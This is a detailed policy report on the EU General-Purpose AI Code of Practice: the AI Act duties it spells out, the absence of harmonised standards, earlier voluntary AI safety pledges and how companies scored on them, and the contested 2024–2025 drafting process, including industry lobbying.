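# The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and the use of codes as interim rules until standards exist

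## Why the AI Act needed interim rules for general-purpose models

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers of large AI models can sign to show that they meet their duties under European Union law. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but developers must still meet the duties, which come from the AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

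The AI Act set broad duties for developers of general-purpose models and gave them a year to prepare. In EU product law, technical standards normally supply the detail, but nobody had started to write one for these models. Legislators therefore provided for a code of practice that companies could use until a standard was ready.

### What the Act requires of model developers

The AI Act is mostly product-safety law. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or policing. Some other systems carry only disclosure duties, and most carry none. A system's category depends on its intended use. This works for a tool that sorts job applications, but much less well for a model like the one behind ChatGPT, because the same model can draft contracts in one product and tutor children in another,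 and its developer may know little about either.

The final Act therefore has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models. The legal definition, reprinted in Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, covers a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many products. The duties fall on the provider, roughly the company or body that develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers based inside or outside the Union.

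Every provider has four main duties under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rights holders' opt-outs;
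- publish a summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights and architecture public are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Systemic risk is the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. The European Commission describes it as the risk of large-scale harm from models at the current frontier, or from others with an equivalent impact. The legal definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes serious effects, catastrophic or not, on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, where the harm can spread through the many products that use a model. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than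 10^25 computing operations.

Article 55 also requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make them misbehave), and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Providers must track and report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

The Act states these duties very briefly. The central one is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". An engineer cannot tell from those words how many tests are enough, or how much remaining risk should stop a release. The duty to evaluate refers to "standardised protocols", yet no European standard for evaluating general-purpose models existed when the Act took effect. There is a good case for writing law this way, since detailed rules about AI would age badly, but it only works if somebody writes down the detail elsewhere.

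### How standards usually supply the detail

Under EU product law, legislators normally set the essential requirements, and a standards body works out how to meet them in practice. The Commission starts the process by sending a standardisation request to bodies such as the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. In June 2021 the two set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, which brings together experts from industry, academia and civil society.

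*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the next steps. Working groups draft the text in a controlled vocabulary, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An annex maps the requirements to specific provisions of the law, and consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping. The national standards bodies then comment and vote. If the Commission finds that the text matches the law, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect.

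Following a harmonised standard gives a company a presumption of conformity. If a company sells a hiring tool and follows a harmonised standard on risk management, authorities must presume that the tool meets the Act's risk-management requirement, and the burden of disproving it moves to them, according to the European Commission's guidance on standards. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so a standard on data quality would not help with cybersecurity. Without a standard, the company has to show from scratch that it complies, and the authority has to judge evidence in a form it may never have seen.

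The same mechanism is available for general-purpose models. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* gives the amended text, under which a model that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. Article 40 also requires the Commission to issue standardisation requests "without undue delay". These requests must cover all the requirements for high-risk systems, but they need to cover the duties for models only "as applicable", which leaves the Commission more room. Legislators evidently expected standards for models eventually, because Article 53 lets providers rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is published.

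### A request that left models out

The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal. It replaced that request with its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The decision lists ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and ties them to Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act. Those articles concern high-risk systems and do not include Articles 53 and 55, which set obligations for providers of general-purpose models.

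The omission was deliberate. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a paper from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, had already noted that the original request excluded the obligations for general-purpose models. The standards would affect these models only indirectly, when they are components of high-risk systems. A hiring tool built on a large language model would have to meet the standards, but the model's developer would get no guidance from them on its own duties.

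The two parts of the Act also ran to different timetables.

| Date | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | No request for standards | Commission requests standards |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | Act enters into force |
| 2 May 2025 | Code of practice due | |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin to apply | |
| 31 August 2025 | | Standards due under the June 2025 request |
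| 2 August 2026 | Commission can fine providers | Original start of most requirements |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | | Start of requirements after the 2026 postponement |

Model providers had one year between the Act's entry into force and their first duties, and no standard was in preparation. For the following year, the duties applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaching them, which eased the problem but did not remove it.

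The Commission probably could not have closed the gap in time by adding models to its request. Work on the high-risk standards began more than a year before the Act, and they still came late. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024. The June 2025 request then gave them about ten weeks to finish all ten subjects, while the Commission said in its own guidance that it expected the first standards only in 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, cites the late standards as one reason for the postponement.

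The delay is partly due to standards bodies working by consensus among many interests. The Joint Research Centre reported that participants had trouble agreeing even on which new documents to write and what each should cover. They also could not simply adopt international standards, because those tend to deal with risks to the organisation using AI, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights.

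AI is also hard to standardise. A standard needs tests that independent laboratories can repeat with similar results, and Bisconti and Galisai give several reasons why this is difficult for AI. The same model can return different outputs for the same input. Developers update models often, so a test done at launch soon goes out of date. Harmful behaviour in language models can depend on a particular combination of prompts and tools, which a single score will not show. They argue from engineering practice, not measurements, and discuss AI standards in general. But these difficulties seem at least as serious for the most capable general-purpose models, where the tests are newest.

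### The bargain of late 2023

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the EU's two legislative bodies were still working out their positions. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online. It wanted to apply the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems once the Commission had adopted a further act adapting those requirements. The European Parliament's text of June 2023, which Inside Privacy summarised at the committee stage, instead wrote obligations directly into the law for providers of "foundation models", then the usual name for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Neither the Council's position nor the Parliament's included codes of practice.

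In November 2023, weeks before the last round of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for these models. They backed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as Reuters put it in *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), carried by the Inquirer. They proposed no sanctions at first, Euractiv reported in *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The three governments did not want to impose untested norms on developers. They proposed that developers publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails, and they allowed for European standards later.

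European developers stood to gain from this. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, recorded in its survey of the negotiations that Mistral, a French company, had complained loudly about the cost of compliance. Critics thought codes without outside checks or penalties would be little more than statements of good intent, and a group of AI experts wrote to the German government to say so.

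As of 1 December, Parliament insisted on requirements, while France, Germany and Italy still wanted self-regulation. The Commission and Spain, which chaired the Council at the time, favoured two tiers, with heavier duties for the most powerful models. The Commission had already offered a compromise text, which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) judged to keep the tiers but weaken the rules overall.

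Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December that included binding duties in two tiers, along with codes of practice that the new AI Office would help draw up. Agence Europe reported that companies could face fines of €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover for breaching their obligations under the Act. Such negotiations leave no public record, so outsiders cannot be certain how the codes were added. The joint paper is the most likely source, since neither institution had asked for codes before. If so, the idea changed considerably, because the three governments had wanted codes to replace statutory duties, while the Act uses a code to spell out such duties.

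### What Article 56 provides

Article 56 is the legal basis for the codes. Under it, the AI Office "shall encourage and facilitate" their drafting and may invite all providers of general-purpose models, along with national authorities, to participate. Civil society groups, academics, independent experts and companies that build on the models "may support the process". Providers therefore have a somewhat stronger position than everyone else. The article does not specify who writes the codes, so the AI Office could design the drafting process largely as it liked.

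It is more specific about content. A code should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and four matters in particular:

- how providers keep their documentation up to date as technology and markets change;
- how detailed the summary of training content should be;
- which types of systemic risk exist at Union level, and where they come from;
- how providers should assess, manage and document those risks, in proportion to their severity and probability.

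A code should also state its objectives and contain commitments or measures, with performance indicators where appropriate. Its participants should report regularly to the AI Office on what they have done. Much of this wording is weak, since the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, "shall aim to ensure" that a code has these features. A provider whose models pose no systemic risk can follow only the parts of a code that cover Article 53.

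As adopted in 2024, the Act had the AI Office and the Board jointly assess whether a code was adequate. Since the AI Omnibus, the Commission makes that assessment and must take the utmost account of the Board's opinion. A provider can demonstrate compliance by following an adequate code, but this does not give it the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

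The Act also provided for the possibility that no code would be ready by 2 August 2025, or that the AI Office would find it inadequate. In either case, the Commission could write common rules itself and adopt them through a committee of member-state representatives. This gave providers a reason to take part even if they disliked the idea of a code, because they would have had less say in the Commission's rules. But the Commission had no obligation to step in, and its power to do so arose on the same day that the duties began to apply. If the drafting had collapsed, providers would have been subject to Articles 53 and 55 with no official account of how to meet them until the Commission wrote one.

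## Voluntary codes for advanced AI outside the EU, 2023 and 2024

While EU legislators were working on the AI Act, other governments began asking AI developers for voluntary promises. Five sets appeared between July 2023 and December 2024, one each from the United States, Canada, the G7 group of large economies, a summit in Seoul and an industry body in China. Many companies that now have duties under the AI Act signed at least one. No statute required companies to keep these promises, so the results give some idea of what a code achieves without legal backing. Researchers have since scored how companies responded to two of the five sets.

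### Who promised what

President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. Less than three months later, on 21 July, the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by those four companies plus Amazon, Inflection and Meta. It had consulted 20 other governments by then, according to the fact sheet in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), held in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. Eight more companies signed in September, including Nvidia and IBM, and Apple signed in July 2024.

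The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the full text of the commitments. Companies should have both staff and outsiders test their models adversarially (red-teaming), protect unreleased model weights (a model's learned numbers), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They should also publish each major model's capabilities and limits and help users recognise AI-generated images and sound. The other commitments concern sharing information about risks, research on societal harms, and using AI on problems such as cancer.

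Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than any released at the time, so a company could launch a rival to GPT-4 without having promised to red-team it. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers models more powerful than the company's own best model. Companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues, and nobody was responsible for checking that companies kept them. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place. In 2026 they exist alongside state laws and a White House accord signed that September.

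Canada's industry department wrote its code after a short consultation in the summer of 2023 and launched it on 27 September. The code divides its measures between developers and "managers", the organisations that run a system once it is in use (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023). It includes more measures for systems the public can use. Developers of these systems should, for example, commission third-party audits before release and describe the types of training data they used. The code imposes no duty to report, and no body checks compliance.

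Six organisations joined the 40 signatories of Canada's voluntary code in March 2025, when the government also issued a guide for managers, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025). The code is still in place in 2026. Its 46 signatories include BlackBerry, Mastercard and the Toronto model developer Cohere, but not Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI. Most signatories seem to use or adapt AI systems, so the code covers few of the companies that train the largest models.

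The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* came out in October 2023, five months after the group launched the process under Japan's presidency. The G7 governments wrote it together with the EU, which takes part in their meetings. Its eleven actions cover most of the White House list and add technical standards and safeguards for personal data and copyright. It has no list of signatories. The G7 called on organisations to follow it while governments worked on more lasting rules, and promised to develop monitoring tools.

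Those tools took more than a year to develop. The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) describes how the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, drafted a questionnaire at the G7's request and piloted it in 2024 with 20 organisations from ten countries. When the questionnaire opened in February 2025, thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, had promised to report, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). The first round produced 25 reports. A simpler version followed in May 2026, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, and OECD (2026) counted more than 50 pledges to use it.

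By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 35 reports from that year, including ones from Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in Korea. Amazon and Mistral AI had pledged to use the new version but were not yet on the list. Meta and xAI have never appeared on it. The OECD publishes the reports without reviewing or verifying them. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026), at the Brookings Institution, found that the framework's flexibility had let very different organisations take part. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, reported that the first answers varied widely, partly because the questionnaire had so little structure.

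Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and co-hosted the next, the AI Seoul Summit, with South Korea six months later. On 21 May 2024 the two governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with 16 companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025.

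Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, due in France in early 2025. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also repeats the eight White House commitments almost point by point. The idea of a framework came from the industry. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such documents. Companies should share further details with their home governments "as appropriate", but no one is responsible for judging the frameworks or following up with companies that fail to publish one. The commitments have no end date, and the British government last changed its list of signatories in February 2025.

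In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body with government backing, published safety commitments by 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei. The companies promised to test their models for safety, set up internal safety teams and be more open about what their models can do. Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed the separate Seoul commitments. None of the three had published a safety framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

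### One promise in four versions

The four government-backed texts are broadly similar but differ a good deal in what they would oblige a company to do. For example, only the Seoul text contains the full promise to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds.

| Text | What the company writes | Risk thresholds | If the risk is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Public reports on major new models, including safety tests | None | Not specified |
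| Canada, September 2023 | A risk management framework, which it need not publish | None | Proportionate mitigation |
| G7 Hiroshima, October 2023 | Risk management policies, which it should disclose | None | A general statement against systems that pose "substantial risks" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A public safety framework for severe risks | Required, with reasons and examples | No development or deployment if mitigation fails |

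Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen. Under the White House text, the developer should have tested for this and should report the result as far as it responsibly can. It may then release the model. The Canadian code asks for proportionate mitigation and lets the developer decide what is proportionate. Under the Hiroshima code, the developer should address the danger and avoid posing substantial risks, but the code has no test for "substantial".

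Under the Seoul text, the developer should already have published the threshold at which such help becomes intolerable, how it chose that threshold, and what it will do on reaching it. If no safeguard brings the risk back below the threshold, the developer must not deploy the model. This is a much firmer promise, though the developer still sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. Outsiders, including home governments "as appropriate", only give input.

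### How companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 signatories, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

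The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The top six companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was 17%, according to the abstract. The results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores listed there fit only the lower figure. Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because half of the companies make no image or audio models and mostly got full marks by default.

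These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models but no other evidence, and some have good reason to keep security details private. The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. For instance, all 16 reported what their models can do, but they might have done so anyway because it helps sell the models.

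The simplest measure of compliance with the Seoul commitments is whether a signatory has published a framework. Twelve of the 20 had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The eight that had not include the three Chinese signatories, Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. By elimination, the other two are IBM and Samsung Electronics.

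In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54%.

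The benchmark is meant to be aspirational and sets a higher standard than the Seoul text, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company broke most of its promises. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Under the Seoul text, however, it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them.

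### Whether such pledges are worth having

The most obvious advantage of voluntary codes is speed. The White House secured its commitments in less than three months and the G7 agreed its code in five, while the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Pledges can also cover companies that no single legislature can bind. The Seoul list includes American, Chinese, Emirati, French and Korean developers, which is rare for a document on AI safety.

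There is also decent evidence that pledges create a common vocabulary. The White House, Hiroshima and Seoul texts all call for red-teaming, protection of model weights and public reports on capabilities and limits. The first two name many of the same dangers, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. At least three companies had safety frameworks before Seoul, and twelve had them by the end of 2025. Some might have written one anyway, but the increase is large for a document without legal force. As Stelling and colleagues note, California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them.

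Vague wording is the most common complaint, and the scoring exercise supports it. The White House text commits companies to "protecting children". Meta earned that point for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Wang and colleagues decided to credit any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct worked against the commitment, because they found no better rule in the text. They came to doubt whether such general commitments mean much.

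The commitments also carry no penalty for companies that break them. The eight Seoul signatories without a framework faced none, and outside researchers had to count them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that more transparency would not solve this by itself, since many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose independent auditors with access to non-public information. When the British government announced the Seoul commitments, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

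Companies can also drop a promise quietly. The Seoul text allows them to change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons, but Stelling and colleagues found several commitments that had weakened with no clear justification. xAI's draft framework, for example, set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised in its framework, and the model exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. The draft was not binding, but a threshold seems to serve little purpose if the developer can remove it after a model exceeds it.

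On balance, the pledges did more to get companies to write down commitments than to make them keep those commitments. Neither scoring study shows that a pledge stopped or delayed a release, though neither was designed to test this.

### What the EU drafters took

The AI Act required the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it organised the drafting of codes. The clearest parallel is with the Seoul commitments, since the EU Code's safety chapter also requires a framework, which signatories must supply to the AI Office. The Seoul deadline of early 2025 fell in the middle of the EU drafting, so the drafters could read the frameworks that companies were publishing. Stelling and colleagues describe such frameworks as a source and point of reference for legislation.

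Other overlaps are harder to trace. Adversarial testing, cybersecurity and incident reporting all have counterparts in the White House or Hiroshima texts, but Article 55 of the Act already required them, so the drafters could have included them without the pledges. Some of the influence also ran the other way. According to Hersey, several organisations that reported under the Hiroshima process said EU legislation had shaped how they govern AI.

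## How the Code was drafted, September 2024 to July 2025

The AI Office opened the drafting of the Code to nearly 1,000 participants. The 13 experts who wrote it produced three public drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text came out on 10 July, ten weeks after the legal deadline. Model developers had separate workshops with the experts, and much of the criticism since then concerns how far the developers shaped the result.

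### Experts, participants and providers

The AI Office first leaned towards a closed process and opened it under outside pressure, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The office could draw on the failure of the EU's 2018 code on disinformation, which many critics saw as a list of minimum promises by the companies. The Commission then pushed the companies to do better, brought in civil society and got participants to accept an independent academic as chair. An opinion piece in Euronews (2024) described that experience as the blueprint for the AI Code.

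The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and held a public consultation, which drew 427 submissions by September. The opening plenary took place online on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a web page about the process. Model providers, companies that build on their models, industry associations, civil society groups, rightsholders and academics took part, and public bodies from around the world attended as observers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, in which two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying investigate and criticise the drafting, counts nearly 400 approved organisations.

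The AI Office chose the experts for their knowledge and independence, which included having no financial interests, and aimed for a mix of genders and countries. It divided them among four working groups and split the first group in two.

| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency | Nuria Oliver, computer scientist | Rishi Bommasani |
| 1. Copyright | Alexander Peukert, law professor | Céline Castets-Renard |
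| 2. Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald, AI researcher | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4. Governance of risk | Marietje Schaake, technology policy specialist and former member of the European Parliament | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

The vice-chairs also came from computer science, law and AI governance. In each round, the chairs presented a draft, discussed it in online working groups and took written comments for two to four weeks. They also briefed the member states and the European Parliament. Model providers could take part in the rounds and also had their own workshops with the chairs, starting on 23 October 2024. The European Commission justified the workshops by calling providers the Code's "main addressees".

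### Three drafts in four months

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came out on 14 November, about six weeks after the plenary. It ran to 36 pages, with boxes throughout the text containing open questions for participants, such as how to define tiers of severity and who would count as a suitable outside evaluator. The chairs wrote that they had not had time for detailed proposals. They listed two earlier sets of pledges, the G7 code and the Seoul commitments, among their sources.

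Participants had two weeks to respond and sent 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Three weeks after that deadline, on 19 December, the chairs presented the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). It was twice as long as the first, as Laura Caroli noted in CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. It also briefly explained what the chairs had changed and why, so readers can see who had asked for some of the changes.

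Caroli found that the second draft was softer in some places and stricter in others. "Signatories will" often became "signatories commit to", which stressed that the Code was voluntary, and a new line stated that reporting an incident was not an admission of wrongdoing. But companies would have to review their Safety and Security Frameworks every six months instead of once a year. For the most severe risks, they would also have to put roughly as much effort into drawing out a model's capabilities during testing as they put into their leading non-safety research projects.

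The third draft was due in the week of 17 February 2025 and arrived on 11 March. The chairs wanted it to reflect the feedback and to be legally robust, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a commentary written during the delay. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes the text as more streamlined. It had 18 commitments, down from 21 in the second draft. Two applied to all providers and 16 only to providers of models with systemic risk.

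The chairs' comments on the process are mostly about time. In the second draft, they called the feedback "extremely helpful" and said it had led to substantial changes, but they had focused on clarifying individual provisions and had not yet made the parts fit together. They warned readers not to treat unchanged passages as settled, because "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they still asked for more time to consult and deliberate. This was the last public draft, so participants had no chance to comment on a text that the chairs considered nearly finished.

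### Four provisions, draft by draft

Four examples show how much the text moved, and in which direction.

| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Later texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks that every provider must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Five, still including discrimination | Four, without discrimination |
| Outside testing before release | "sufficient independent expert testing" | Only if the model may add risk or the provider lacks expertise | Final text: required, with exceptions for similarly safe models and a lack of evaluators |
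| Datasets from third parties | "reasonable copyright due diligence" | Seek assurances and, if these fall short, check random samples | Third draft: "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
| Performance indicators | None yet | Preliminary examples, some with numbers | Final text: none |

The first draft listed six risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft moved automated AI research under "loss of human oversight" and separately listed "additional risks for consideration", such as privacy infringements and major accidents.

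The third draft moved discrimination to the optional list. Google and Microsoft had asked for this in identical wording, in papers to member states that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. Providers would have to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights group, objected that providers themselves would decide what was foreseeable. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission expressing "great concern".

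The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that they caused the change, because the chairs also had a legal reason to make it. The Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most capable models, but even a fairly simple hiring model can discriminate on a large scale. Optional risks were already in the first draft, which stated that providers "may" identify further risks, including to privacy and fundamental rights, so the second draft's commitment to consider them was slightly stronger.

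The chairs acknowledged pressure from both sides over outside testing. Providers had told them that there were still few qualified evaluators, that mandatory testing would be onerous, and that it could turn into a system of pre-approval. Other participants wanted mandatory testing before every release. As a compromise, the second draft let providers test a new model in-house if it closely resembled one already on the EU market. If the model had new capabilities, in biology for example, the provider would have to look for outside assessors, but could use its own staff if a good-faith search found none. It could also reject the assessors' advice, as long as it recorded the disagreement in its Model Report.

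Caroli called this probably the most notable change in industry's favour. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed with the safety groups that such testing should be mandatory. Few respondents had objected to testing after release, and the second draft added legal protection for outside researchers who act in good faith.

The chairs also dropped a requirement that the safety report sent to the AI Office be the same one the company used for its own decisions. Some respondents had warned that the requirement would lead legal departments to insist on approving research into systemic risks before it began. Their worry seems reasonable, but the AI Office lost a simple safeguard against reports written just to satisfy it.

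Copyright caused the most resistance. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's pushback on outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Google and Microsoft argued that the second draft's measures on datasets and lawful access would "reverse the burden of proof". The third draft no longer required providers to assess whether datasets they acquired from others had been collected lawfully, only to make reasonable efforts to obtain information about them. Corporate Europe Observatory describes a general shift from obligations to encouragements, though on datasets, at least, the second draft had already asked only for "reasonable and proportionate efforts".

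Rightsholders thought even the earlier drafts gave them too little. The European Writers' Council wanted a list of every work used in training, because authors cannot complain about a use they do not know about. *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the academic publishers' association STM, reports that publishers and other rightsholders warned that the third draft could undermine protections in existing law. Spain and other governments called for a comprehensive revision. The final copyright chapter has five measures, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), compared with eleven in the second draft.

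All the performance indicators were removed. One example in the second draft was that 100% of the risks a provider identified should have a tier at which the risk becomes unacceptable. Another was that outside assessors should get access to a released model within 30 days of asking. Caroli had urged the chairs to streamline such time limits, which the Act does not mention, and to make clear that missing one would not lead to a fine. The access deadline would have been useful to researchers, but many of the indicators measured only whether a document or procedure existed, so removing them probably did less harm than it might seem.

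No study appears to have systematically compared the submissions with the changes. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, finds that industry shaped the Code "to a significant extent", but does not measure this. Corporate Europe Observatory relies on interviews and leaked papers, and concentrates on requests that succeeded. A proper test would also need to include failed requests from every side. As a first step towards such a test, lists of who took part in each round would help, and a researcher has requested them from the AI Office through the document-request site AsktheEU.

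### Complaints about access

Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported list for the provider workshops, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 other organisations could not attend. The Commission had promised to share the minutes with all participants, but people involved in the process said it did not.

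Civil society groups could attend the working groups and plenaries but found it hard to say much there. They had to submit questions in advance on a platform where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally took up the ten most popular. During meetings, participants could not unmute themselves or write comments and could only react with emojis. Some deadlines for requesting a slot to speak about a document passed before anyone had seen it. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when organisers said that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders left the process, while other groups stayed because they feared that the text would get weaker without them.

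The fast pace made these problems worse, since many groups had only one or two people to follow the whole process. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that even some who praised the process as inclusive saw its pace and the technical knowledge it required as barriers to taking part.

There are reasonable replies to some of this. The Act did not require the AI Office to involve civil society at all. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain suggested that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which civil society got a place in the process and providers got direct access. The chairs also needed information from providers about training and testing, some of it confidential. That justifies separate meetings, but it is hard to see why it would justify withholding even edited minutes.

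Companies had the opposite complaint. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology industry association, also argued for better representation of developers, more time between drafts and stronger protection for trade secrets. Caroli warned that a code made "against" industry would have no legitimacy.

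Estimates of who took part differ widely. Caroli put industry at roughly 20% of participants, while the European Partnership for Democracy put it at nearly half and civil society at only 11%. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since Caroli counts rightsholders' organisations as civil society and others might count publishers as industry. Head counts are also a poor measure of influence, because thirty-odd companies had regular meetings with the drafters while other participants competed for ten question slots.

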